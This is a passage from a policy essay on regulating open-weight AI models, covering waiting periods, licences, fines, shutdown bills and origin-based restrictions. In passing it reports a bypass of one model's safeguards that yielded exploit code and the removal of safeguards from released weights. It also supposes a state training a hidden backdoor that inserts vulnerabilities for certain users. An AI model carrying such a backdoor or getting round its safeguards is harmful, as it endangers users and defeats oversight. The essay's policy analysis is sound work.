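The choice of what to measure matters at least as much as the percentage allowed. Suppose an attack has five independent steps, and an amateur using the best current model has a 50% chance of success at each. He completes the attack with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%. If a new model raises his chance at each step by 5%, to 52.5%, his chance of completing the attack rises by 28%, because the improvements multiply. After ten such releases, if defences stay the same, his chance at each step has risen by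 63%, to 81%, and his chance of completing the attack is 36%, more than eleven times what it was at the start. A regulator who allowed a 5% improvement per release on a test of individual skills would have permitted this entire increase.

A legislature can limit the total increase over successive releases by adding a cap measured from a fixed date. Suppose each release may exceed the previous best model by up to 5%, but none may exceed the January 2027 level by more than 20%. The cap then allows only three full 5% increases, since 1.05^4 is about 1.22. A foreign model may exceed the cap, as it may exceed any fixed threshold, but someone would then at least have to decide openly whether to raise it.

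### Helen Toner's adaptation buffer

The case for a waiting period draws heavily on Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, although she does not propose a mandatory wait of any particular length. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, was replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that called for keeping AI models capable of catastrophic misuse away from malicious actors.

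Toner argues that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. A government concerned only with the most advanced systems at any given time can therefore watch a handful of companies with enormous data centres. But to keep a fixed capability out of circulation, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, it would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. She concludes that trying to prevent access permanently would require a great deal of surveillance and would still fail.

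She thinks the danger remains, and she criticises defenders of open models who stop at the claim that control is impossible. She proposes using the time between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its arrival in models that anyone can get. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", because people already know what attackers will soon be able to do. NTIA had observed in 2024 that closed models were good indicators of what open ones would later be able to do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also argued for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread to a given extent, because limiting the spread gets harder as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

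Toner's examples of adaptation, many of which don't require AI, include helping critical infrastructure operators improve their security, building the best closed models into defensive software, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as a sketch and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and Toner favours modest delays of this kind. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that defenders start sooner. This places no burden on open developers. She admits that the approach could fail if several dangers arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking. In the second case there would be no buffer, because people would have the weights before anyone knew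 what the models could do.

Turning this into law requires a start date for the waiting period. If the period starts when a closed developer first sells a model with the capability, a company that uses its best model only internally never triggers it. If it starts when the company announces the capability, the company controls when its open competitors may publish, and could hold them back for a year by reading its own test results generously. An independent tester should therefore confirm the capability and publish the start date. The rule must also cover a capability that appears first in an open model. The simplest approach is to start the period when that model passes the test, so that its developer does not have to wait for a closed company to catch up.

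Existing American measures offer much shorter waits. Under EO 14409, a June 2026 executive order, developers can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor*. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order bars its use as a compulsory licence. The same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of screened institutions at the government's request, then released it fully about 13 days later, which is enough time to fix a few bugs but not to retrain a power grid's staff.

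### How far open models are behind

How much delay a waiting period adds depends on how long open developers would have taken anyway. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks the gap between open and closed models, which Epoch put at about four months in May 2026. Epoch compares general capability, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking tasks, and its July figure for GLM-5.2 was four to seven months. Both figures measure how much earlier a closed model had reached the same performance as an open one.

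Neither figure is a safe basis for a rule about pathogens. In a general index, a small gap in programming can mask a large one in virology, and the British estimate covers only one open model in one field. Developers can also train for popular benchmarks, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than they are in use. The lag is usually measured from a closed model's release, but its developer had the model earlier and may have shared it with selected defenders. Those defenders would have more time to prepare than the published lag suggests, while a small hospital that first hears of the danger on release day would not get that extra time.

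### What a twelve-month wait buys

Suppose that an open model would normally match a new closed capability after 4 months, and that a law makes open developers wait 12. If everybody complies, the law buys 8 months. Now suppose that a developer outside the law's reach publishes an equivalent model at month 6. The capability is out, and the law has bought only 2 months. In general,

time gained = min(W, U) − L

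where W is the required wait, U is the month in which an unbound developer publishes, and L is the natural lag. (If W is shorter than L, the law gains nothing.) Leakage is the share of the intended gain that disappears because the capability becomes available from elsewhere.

| First unbound release | Total time for defenders | Time gained by the law | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None before month 12 | 12 months | 8 months | 0% |
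| Month 9 | 9 months | 5 months | 37.5% |
| Month 6 | 6 months | 2 months | 75% |
| Month 4 | 4 months | 0 months | 100% |

The bottom row matters most. The natural lag is the time until the first open model catches up, and in 2026 the developers closest to catching up were Chinese. If an American law does not bind them, the release at month 4 still happens, and the law delays only American models that would have come out later. A law therefore helps only if it binds the developers who would otherwise publish first.

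Even if the law gives defenders more time, the gain may be too short to matter. Suppose they gain 2 months, until the unbound release at month 6. A defence that takes 5 months to put in place is ready in time, whereas without the law it would have been a month late. A defence that takes 10 months is late either way, and the extra time may not help it at all. A legislature should therefore find out how long the defences take before it chooses the length of the wait.

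For software, that time has to include how long it takes most users to install a fix. Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. If a defender uses a closed model to find a vulnerability and publishes the fix in the last week of a waiting period, the fix may therefore reveal the vulnerability to attackers before most users have installed it.

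## What developers and hosts must do, and how the duty is enforced

A waiting period is only one of the duties a law could impose on a developer whose model crosses its threshold. From lightest to heaviest, the developer might have to:

1. publish test results;
2. pass a test before publishing the weights;
3. notify the government and wait;
4. release the model in stages;
5. limit downloads to vetted users;
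6. obtain a licence;
7. refrain from releasing the weights at all.

The order is approximate, because a test that no model can pass amounts to a ban, and a licence granted within a week is a lighter burden than a twelve-month wait.

The duties also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. A developer that only has to give notice can release the model once the waiting period ends, but one that needs a licence must keep waiting. An agency with too few staff will therefore let the models it hasn't reviewed through under a notice rule and hold them back under a licensing rule.

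The FRONTIER Act shows that disclosure, the lightest duty, prevents little. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer must publish its assessments of catastrophic risk and may not knowingly mislead readers about the results. But it may redact trade secrets, and it may release a model after reporting that the model is dangerous. The report could still lead a hosting site to refuse the file or an official to intervene. A duty to notify and wait gives the official more time and defenders a head start, but it achieves little else unless somebody has the power to stop the release.

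NTIA's 2024 *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the US government's options for restricting weights. The government could prohibit their wide distribution, control their export, license the firms that receive them, or limit users to access through an API or a website. It could also require staged release or official approval at each stage. The two alternatives NTIA presented were to monitor the field and prepare to act, or to accept openness and perhaps subsidise it.

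NTIA noted that restriction would leave rival countries less American work to build on, and that limits on models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to build. The drawbacks it listed were weaker outside scrutiny, slower safety research and the risk of driving investment abroad. It thought narrow restrictions might do less harm than broad ones. It added that people make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults with models well below the 10 billion parameters that then defined a "dual-use" model, so a restriction on large models would not cover those models. Monitoring would avoid some of these drawbacks, but it would need expert staff across government and could burden small companies with disclosures.

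Some commenters also told NTIA that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for open-source software. But Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued that there is no general right to distribute weights. If the First Amendment does protect their publication, an American court would probably be more suspicious of a licence, which forbids publication until an official agrees, than of a duty to report test results.

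### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in the summer of 2026, citing the risk that people would use its skills for harm. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened the API, and finally it released the weights. Its statement about the release is dated 14 August, and the weights were public by September, when Anthropic was testing a modified copy.

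Tse and colleagues do not name the partners or say how long each stage lasted or what the partners found, so it is hard to tell how much the staging achieved. Until the last stage, Z.AI could have withdrawn the model if a partner had found something alarming. The partners could also have used the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own software before criminals had it, but Tse and colleagues do not say whether any partner did. Once the weights were released, the earlier controls no longer stopped anyone from removing the safeguards, as Anthropic did.

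A law that required staging would have to define what ends each stage. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Anthony Barrett proposed that developers keep the weights private until a more secure form of access has run for long enough without substantial harm. But a few months without harm on an API are weak evidence that open release would be safe. The API has filters and the developer can close accounts, so the absence of harm may only show that those controls work. The early stages would be good evidence about open release only if the partners examined the model without its safeguards.

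### Downloads for vetted users

A developer could also let only approved users download the weights. This is no longer open release, but it keeps some of the benefits for research and privacy.

Sharing weights only with approved institutions has a weakness, since each one holds a complete copy that could leak. If 100 institutions have the weights and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 20 institutions, it is 18%. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and in early March somebody posted the weights on a peer-to-peer network, where users copy files directly from each other.

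Tse and colleagues mention encryption methods that would let a model run only after an authorised party unlocks it. A leaked file would then be useless on its own, but nobody has yet demonstrated these methods on a model as large as the leading ones.

### Licences and bans

A 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, would have made open release depend on cooperation with the government. Congress.wiki's copy defines "deploy" to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so publishing weights would count as deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to join a federal evaluation programme and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Deploying a system without complying would be illegal and carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

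The strictest recent proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would then need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and each model would need approval before deployment. The department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their authorisation and forfeit assets. The bill is in committee, and Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considers it unlikely to pass in a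 Republican Congress.

Neither that description in Tom's Guide nor the sponsors' summary mentions open weights, but publishing a model's weights would presumably count as distributing it, so the licence would apply. The ban on superintelligence also covers acquiring such a system, so someone who only downloaded one could be committing a crime.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. This wording suits open models, which other people will modify, and a regulator would need something like a worst-case test to apply it. But the definition is loose. People already disagree about whether current models match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and a developer who could face prison would want to know the answer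 before publishing.

Revoking a licence to publish weights, unlike revoking most licences, achieves little. A city can close a restaurant that fails its second inspection. If a regulator revokes a licence after 50,000 people have downloaded the model, the developer must stop distributing it, but the downloaded copies still work. The regulator has to get the decision right the first time, so a careful regulator will be slow.

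### A trade in the other direction

Leading American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation of their models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection, but would require any laboratory that uses it to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once those versions have passed independent risk evaluations.

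The aim is to win back developers who now build on Chinese models. By the think tank's figures, Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%. The think tank partly blames irregular American releases, since a company can't plan around a model that may have no successor.

Most proposals punish a developer for releasing a model too early, but under this scheme a laboratory would lose its legal protection if it released nothing. This is easier to enforce than a fine, because the laboratory has to go to the government to get the benefit. But a laboratory that doesn't want the protection can ignore the scheme. The scheme also puts no new limit on Moonshot, which publishes its best models anyway, or on an American start-up that doesn't want to cooperate with its rivals. It would therefore add tested American models without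 removing any untested ones.

The evaluators could also come under pressure to pass a model, because failing it would delay a release that the laboratory had promised and the government wanted. The Manhattan Institute accepts that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the laboratories' intellectual property, and it thinks a narrow range of models meets all three conditions. That range could disappear if the leading Chinese open model were too dangerous to pass the evaluation, because an American model would then have to be either unsafe or uncompetitive.

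### Whom a regulator can reach

A regulator can try to enforce a restriction at several points between the developer and the person who runs the model.

| Point of contact | What a regulator can observe | What it can order | What evades the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training runs, test results, release plans | Test, delay or withhold the weights | Leaks, theft, release from abroad |
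| Hosting platform | Uploads, download counts, model descriptions | Remove a file, check who downloads it | Renamed copies, mirrors, peer-to-peer sharing |
| Cloud provider | Who rents chips, how many and for how long | Identify customers, refuse to run a model | Private hardware, foreign providers, small models |
| Business user | Contracts, accounts, products | Disclose or stop using a model | A derivative under another name |
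| Individual | Very little | Not to keep or share a copy | A copy on a disk at home |

Only an order to the developer can keep a model out of circulation altogether, because the developer has the only copies before release. Someone may still steal or leak them. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to report unauthorised access to a covered model's weights as a safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A prompt report gives hospitals and software firms a warning, but it does not get the file back. A foreign developer with no staff or money in the country may not respond to an order.

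Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main places left to apply controls after a model's release. Platforms such as Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope can see what people upload and require downloaders to identify themselves. They can automatically find exact copies of a forbidden file, but changing a single weight produces a file that no longer matches. Researchers have methods for tracing a derivative to its original model and for marking weights so that modified copies remain recognisable, but Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat both with some effort. Platforms also have many models to check, since Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 151,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Manhattan Institute.

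ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform, would probably not remove a file in response to an American order. A developer can also release weights without a platform. Mistral, a French company, first published its Mixtral model in December 2023 by posting a link to a peer-to-peer download. No central server holds such a file, so nobody can delete it with one order, and new users can download it as long as anyone who has it keeps sharing it.

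Cloud providers matter most for the largest models. Kimi K3's download is 1.56 terabytes, so a user would need at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights, and more to run the model at a useful speed. Few people own such equipment, and a provider knows who is renting it. But the provider may not know what the customer is running, and finding out would mean inspecting the rented machines, which law-abiding customers would have good reason to dislike. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on an ordinary gaming computer, so cloud providers would not know it was being used.

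Companies that use models in their business are the easiest to regulate, because they keep records and have something to lose. As Amodei argued, they are also the least likely to build weapons. A ban on business use could still affect releases indirectly. Moonshot presumably earns money from the agreements that K3's licence requires of larger hosts, and it would have less reason to make models that those companies could not use. This effect would take years and would not reach the copies of K3 that people already have.

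A legislature can make it a crime for an individual to keep a copy of the weights, but the police would normally learn about the copy only while investigating something else, unless they monitored everyone's computers, which is the surveillance Toner warned about. A possession offence might still be useful against someone who sells models without safeguards, since a seller has to advertise.

### Why penalties must work before release

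Most regulators can limit the damage from a violation after they discover it. For example, an inspector can stop a factory from polluting a river, and the river may recover. Releasing model weights takes only minutes, and the effects continue without the developer's involvement. Punishing the developer afterwards cannot undo the release, so punishment is useful only if the prospect of it deters developers from releasing weights in the first place.

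Even a large fine may be too small to deter a developer. Suppose a developer expects to gain $300 million in customers and investment by publishing a forbidden model, and believes there is a 50% chance that the government will collect a fine. If the developer cares only about money, the fine has to exceed $600 million to deter it. A fine of $10 million a day would exceed that amount only if the violation lasted more than 60 days.

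It is unclear how many days an unlawful release lasts. A developer that publishes the weights on Monday and deletes its page on Tuesday will say that it broke the law for one day and owes $10 million. The government could answer that the violation continues because the model is still available elsewhere. The fine would then keep growing whatever the developer did, so the developer would have no financial reason to take down its own page. A drafter could avoid this dispute by setting a single large penalty for publishing the weights, perhaps as a multiple of what the developer spent on training.

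Even a well-designed fine fails to deter a developer that can't pay it. A start-up with $40 million has no more reason to fear a $10 billion fine than a $100 million one. An employee who leaks the weights anonymously may expect to pay nothing. A legislature could require a deposit or insurance before release, which would at least ensure that money was available, and an insurer would have its own reasons to examine the model. The legislature could also hold executives personally responsible. Under the FRONTIER Act, a person who wilfully violates an emergency order, or directs someone else to, can go to prison for up to 10 years.

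The bill also lets a court act against someone who "is about to violate" an emergency order. The government would not have to show irreparable harm, as it normally would. For open weights, this power is more useful than the fines because it can be used while the weights are still private. But officials can use it only if they know a release is coming, and the developer's public report may not appear until the model is released.

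Some developers would give earlier warning. A "large" developer must send the government a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, but it could finish and publish a model between summaries. A "very large" developer must have an outside assessor, who has to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of concluding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers that give their weights away may earn too little to be required to have an assessor. Requiring developers to tell the regulator 30 days before publishing weights would fill the gap.

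### The AI Kill Switch Act and weights already downloaded

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that defied a Department of Homeland Security order to take any of these steps would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

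The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers a company only if it meets three conditions. The company must operate a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, offer it to others through an API or a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that publishes weights but hosts nothing fails the second condition, so the bill does not apply to it even if the model is dangerous.

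The revenue condition creates another gap. On a literal reading, a model released in July earned nothing in the previous calendar year, so nobody offering it is covered until the following January at the earliest. The text refers to revenue from "such technology", though the drafters may have meant a company's revenue from all its large systems.

Suppose a company that meets the conditions has also published its model's weights. When the department orders a shutdown after an incident, the company turns off its own servers and closes its customers' accounts. Any other company hosting the model can continue unless it earned $500 million from the model last year, and people can keep running copies at home. The order comes only after the department has found that an incident occurred, so it could not have prevented the release.

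The department must update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, and one factor it must consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology is made available". This is the bill's only provision on open weights, and it does not specify whether openness should make coverage more or less likely.

If the department extended the definition to developers that publish weights, those developers would have to maintain the ability to "shut down such technology". California's SB 1047 limited its shutdown duty to copies that the developer controlled, but this bill has no such limit. If a regulator read the duty to include downloaded copies, which developers cannot shut down, the only way to comply would be not to publish. The bill would then have allowed a ban on open release that Congress never voted on. A developer that had already published could face penalties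 of up to $730 million a year for as long as the rule lasted.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act fit open weights better. They would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, which covers publishing weights. An order can apply to particular "channels of access", so the secretary could forbid the release of the weights and let customers keep using the API. These orders would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model on this ground, so they would replace measures like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June.

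An order takes effect when the developer receives it, and a lawsuit does not suspend it automatically. This is especially important for open weights. If filing a lawsuit suspended the order even briefly, the developer could publish the model and make the case moot.

The secretary would have to show that the risk was imminent, which the bill defines only as "present or impending". A model that could help someone release a pathogen next week presumably qualifies. It is less clear whether a model qualifies if publishing its weights would raise the risk of an attack sometime in the next five years. The secretary could argue that the release is imminent and can't be reversed, and the developer could answer that the catastrophe is not imminent. Since the orders are also temporary, they are better suited to delaying a release while somebody examines the model than to keeping the weights private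 permanently.

The orders are much weaker against weights that people have already downloaded. Suppose an American developer publishes a model on Monday and receives an order on Wednesday. The developer must take the file down and, if the order requires it, stop offering the API. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. That would probably include Hugging Face if it kept serving the file from the developer's page after learning of the order. It probably would not include a stranger who copied the file on Tuesday and put it on another site, because he is acting on his own.

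Unless it specifies otherwise, an order under the bill covers derivative models, including any version made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging the original weights. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the original's outputs, so it reaches distillation, which the bill's compute threshold does not address. However, a separate part of the bill determines who must obey the order. A hobbyist in Ohio who removes the model's safeguards has made a covered model, but the order does not bind him because he has no connection with the developer. The secretary could issue a separate order against him only if he counted as a frontier developer, and the bill leaves it unclear whether people who fine-tune other people's models do.

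The penalty of up to $10 million a day has the same limit, since it applies only to people bound by the order. Congress could extend the orders to anyone who knowingly distributes a covered model. That would cover American hosting platforms and cloud companies, and would make the hobbyist liable if he uploaded his version. It still would not cover private copies or foreign sites. It would also raise the First Amendment question in its most serious form, because the government would be forbidding members of the public to pass on something they had obtained lawfully.

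### Moving development out of sight

NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and talent towards more permissive countries, strengthen rivals, and leave the United States and its allies with less influence over how weights spread. If a company moves its release team from San Francisco to Abu Dhabi, the American regulator no longer receives its test results and has no one to contact about flaws. People who stay may share models in private groups, where outside researchers can't examine them. The regulator would then know less about the most dangerous models than before the restriction.

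If American open models disappeared, many of their users could switch to Chinese models in an afternoon. By April 2026, models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, according to the Manhattan Institute. Moving a laboratory abroad is harder, because it needs data centres, chips and investors, and many of its staff have families. A country can also apply its law to any model offered there, wherever it was trained, so moving helps only a developer that is willing to give up that market or break the law.

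A supporter of restriction can accept all this and reply that a rule may reduce misuse without stopping everyone. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could download it from a popular site with one click. The government has the file removed, and 800 of them don't bother to find a mirror or learn to use a peer-to-peer network. The other 200 still get the model, but perhaps some weeks later, which gives defenders time to prepare.

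How much good this does depends on the type of harm. With fraud or sexual images, each additional offender creates additional victims, so deterring 800 of 1,000 offenders prevents a lot of harm even if the remaining 200 are the most active. With a pathogen, the people who give up at the first obstacle were probably never going to finish the laboratory work. Most of the danger comes from the few who persist, and removing a download page will not stop them. Friction might still help the police catch one of them, for example if he has to ask strangers on a forum for a copy.

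The friction may not last, either. Someone can package a forbidden model in a simple app, and the 800 can again get it with one click. A regulator could test the reply by ordering the removal of one model and counting downloads from the main sites and known mirrors before and after. The count would miss private copies and wouldn't identify the downloaders, but it would show whether most users had given up or gone elsewhere.

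## Writing a general rule that names no developer or country

A government can avoid most of these drafting problems by naming the model it wants to restrict. An order that named Kimi K3 would need no compute threshold, capability test or definition of a derivative model, and everyone would know immediately whether it applied to them.

A rule can single out developers in three ways. It can name a model or a company. It can depend on country of origin, for example by covering every developer headquartered in China. Or it can use neutral wording with thresholds that only one developer meets. A ban on publishing models with more than 2.5 trillion parameters names no developer, but in July 2026 it would have blocked K3 and probably no other open model, since Moonshot was advertising K3 as the first of its size.

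A threshold can be fair even if only one developer's model exceeds it, because the first model to cross any sensible danger threshold will be alone above it for a while. Its fairness depends on whether the drafters can justify the number by the harm, and whether the rule will also cover the next developer to reach it. A threshold of 2.5 trillion parameters is hard to justify this way, because no obvious harm begins at that size.

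### The June order against two Anthropic models

The clearest recent case of naming a developer involved Anthropic, an American company, and two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

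Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the government did not publish the order, although an official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had issued it. Anthropic said the letter cited national security and gave no details. Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the concern came from Amazon, which had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With this method, the model identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing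 how to exploit one.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the directive's probable legal basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers, but it had never used one as broadly as it did in this directive.

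Anthropic complied but objected that the bypass was narrow, that the flaws it revealed were minor, and that other companies' models could find them too. It warned that the same standard, applied to everyone, would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking that the order be reversed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

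The department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. The department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

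The order shows the main advantage of naming, which is speed. If a model really could help someone shut down a power grid, few people would want to wait while officials drafted a general rule. An emergency power to name a model therefore makes sense, as long as a general rule follows.

But the order is very hard to evaluate. The government did not state what harm it meant to prevent, so nobody outside it can say whether the order prevented any. The filter blocked one way of getting help from Fable 5, but if Anthropic is right, a foreign attacker could have got the same help elsewhere throughout June. Other developers also could not learn from the order what they should do. OpenAI, for example, could not tell whether GPT-5.5 would be next, or what change would keep it on sale. An evaluator can compare what happens to models just above and just below a general threshold, but cannot make that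 comparison when a rule names its target.

Z.AI launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the ban as evidence that customers could not rely on American models.

### Proposals aimed at Chinese models

In July the discussion moved to country of origin. According to *Reported US Push Against Chinese AI Reflects Anxiety* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Axios reported on 20 July that the Trump administration might move to ban advanced Chinese models. In 2025 officials had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Officials had also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing an advisory discouraging use of their models.

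A government could have good reasons to care where a model comes from. The operator of a service in China, and possibly the Chinese state, receives whatever customers include in their requests. The state might also press a developer to train a hidden behaviour into a model, such as inserting a vulnerability when the prompt indicates that the code is for a defence contractor. A country that runs its hospitals and banks on a rival's models may also be harmed by that dependence in a crisis.

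The data argument is much weaker for open weights than for hosted services. A hospital that runs K3 on its own isolated machines sends no data to Moonshot. A law on where companies may send data would cover hosted services without restricting downloads.

Congress has focused on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a House bill, H.R. 10670, that would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would make the Pentagon exclude models made by listed Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation. Neither bill would restrict open release, and neither had become law by mid-October. In November, Chinese developers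 still feared a wider ban, according to Singh in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

A company's origin is easier to define than a model's. A chip rule of November 2026 depends on whether a company, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China or certain other countries, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Lawyers can usually find out where a headquarters is. But if a firm in Ohio fine-tunes one of Alibaba's Qwen models and a firm in Texas merges the result with an American model, the drafter has to say how much of the merged model can derive from a Chinese one before the rule applies. Section 1651 uses the phrase "substantially derived", and lawyers will dispute what that means.

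An origin rule can also appear to succeed without reducing misuse. As Amodei objected in July, American companies may stop using Chinese models while criminals go on using them. Falling use by American companies is the right measure if the aim is to reduce dependence on China, but it is almost no evidence that misuse has fallen, especially if an equally capable American open model remains available.

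Diplomatic concerns can also determine whether officials apply such a rule. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Any danger from DeepSeek's models presumably did not depend on US relations with China.

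### The White House testing framework

The framework that officials discussed with AI companies on 4 August used origin, openness and capability to determine which models it covers. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, for the Wall Street Journal, that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking skills, as measured by benchmarks. Their developers would voluntarily submit them for testing before release. American open-weight models are exempt, and The Straits Times reported that Chinese open-weight models are also outside the programme.

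The White House has not published the framework, so all of this comes from people familiar with it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the text was still secret on 13 October and lists the models the framework covers among the things outsiders don't know. Axios reported that the framework explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after their release.

Ramkumar's sources expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and thought SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. This split may be innocent, since the first three make some of the most capable closed models. But the same sources said the companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. If officials can define the term after seeing which model is at issue, they can fit the definition to one company while keeping the wording neutral.

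Secrecy makes this harder to detect. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Without the text, a small company can't check whether the framework covers it, and an evaluator can't check whether officials apply it consistently.

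The exemption has two practical reasons. A voluntary programme needs companies that want the government's goodwill, and a source told Axios that China "doesn't care about that". The administration also wants American open models to flourish. Neither reason shows that open models are safer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models largely overlap, so exempting open models also helps the companies that Washington is most worried about.

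### The masked test

A drafter can check a rule for hidden favouritism before it becomes law. The masked test applies the rule to a list of models without names and countries, to see whether it turns on risk alone:

1. List the models that matter, including some that the rule ought to leave alone.
2. Record each model's training compute, its results in worst-case tests, who can get access to it, and its safeguards.
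3. Remove the names and countries, and give the list to someone who did not prepare it.
4. Apply the rule and write down which models it covers.
5. Restore the names, look for a pattern, and explain it by something in the list.

Suppose a draft bars the publication of any model that scores above 65 on a worst-case hacking test, but exempts developers whose safety practices an American-accredited auditor has approved. These four models are invented, and their developers want to publish all of them:

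| Model | Training operations | Worst-case score | Safeguards | Approved audit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | 74 | Refusal training | Yes | Allowed |
| B | 5 × 10^24 | 70 | Refusal training | No | Barred |
| C | 4 × 10^24 | 67 | Filtered data | No | Barred |
| D | 3 × 10^25 | 41 | None | No | Allowed |

The draft allows the model with the highest score and bars two that scored lower. The drafter then restores the names and finds that the allowed model, A, is American and the barred models, B and C, are Chinese. All four models took the same test, and auditing A's developer doesn't change what a stranger can do with A's weights, so the argument that an audit keeps a developer honest about its test results doesn't justify the exemption. The drafter should delete it, which would bar A as well.

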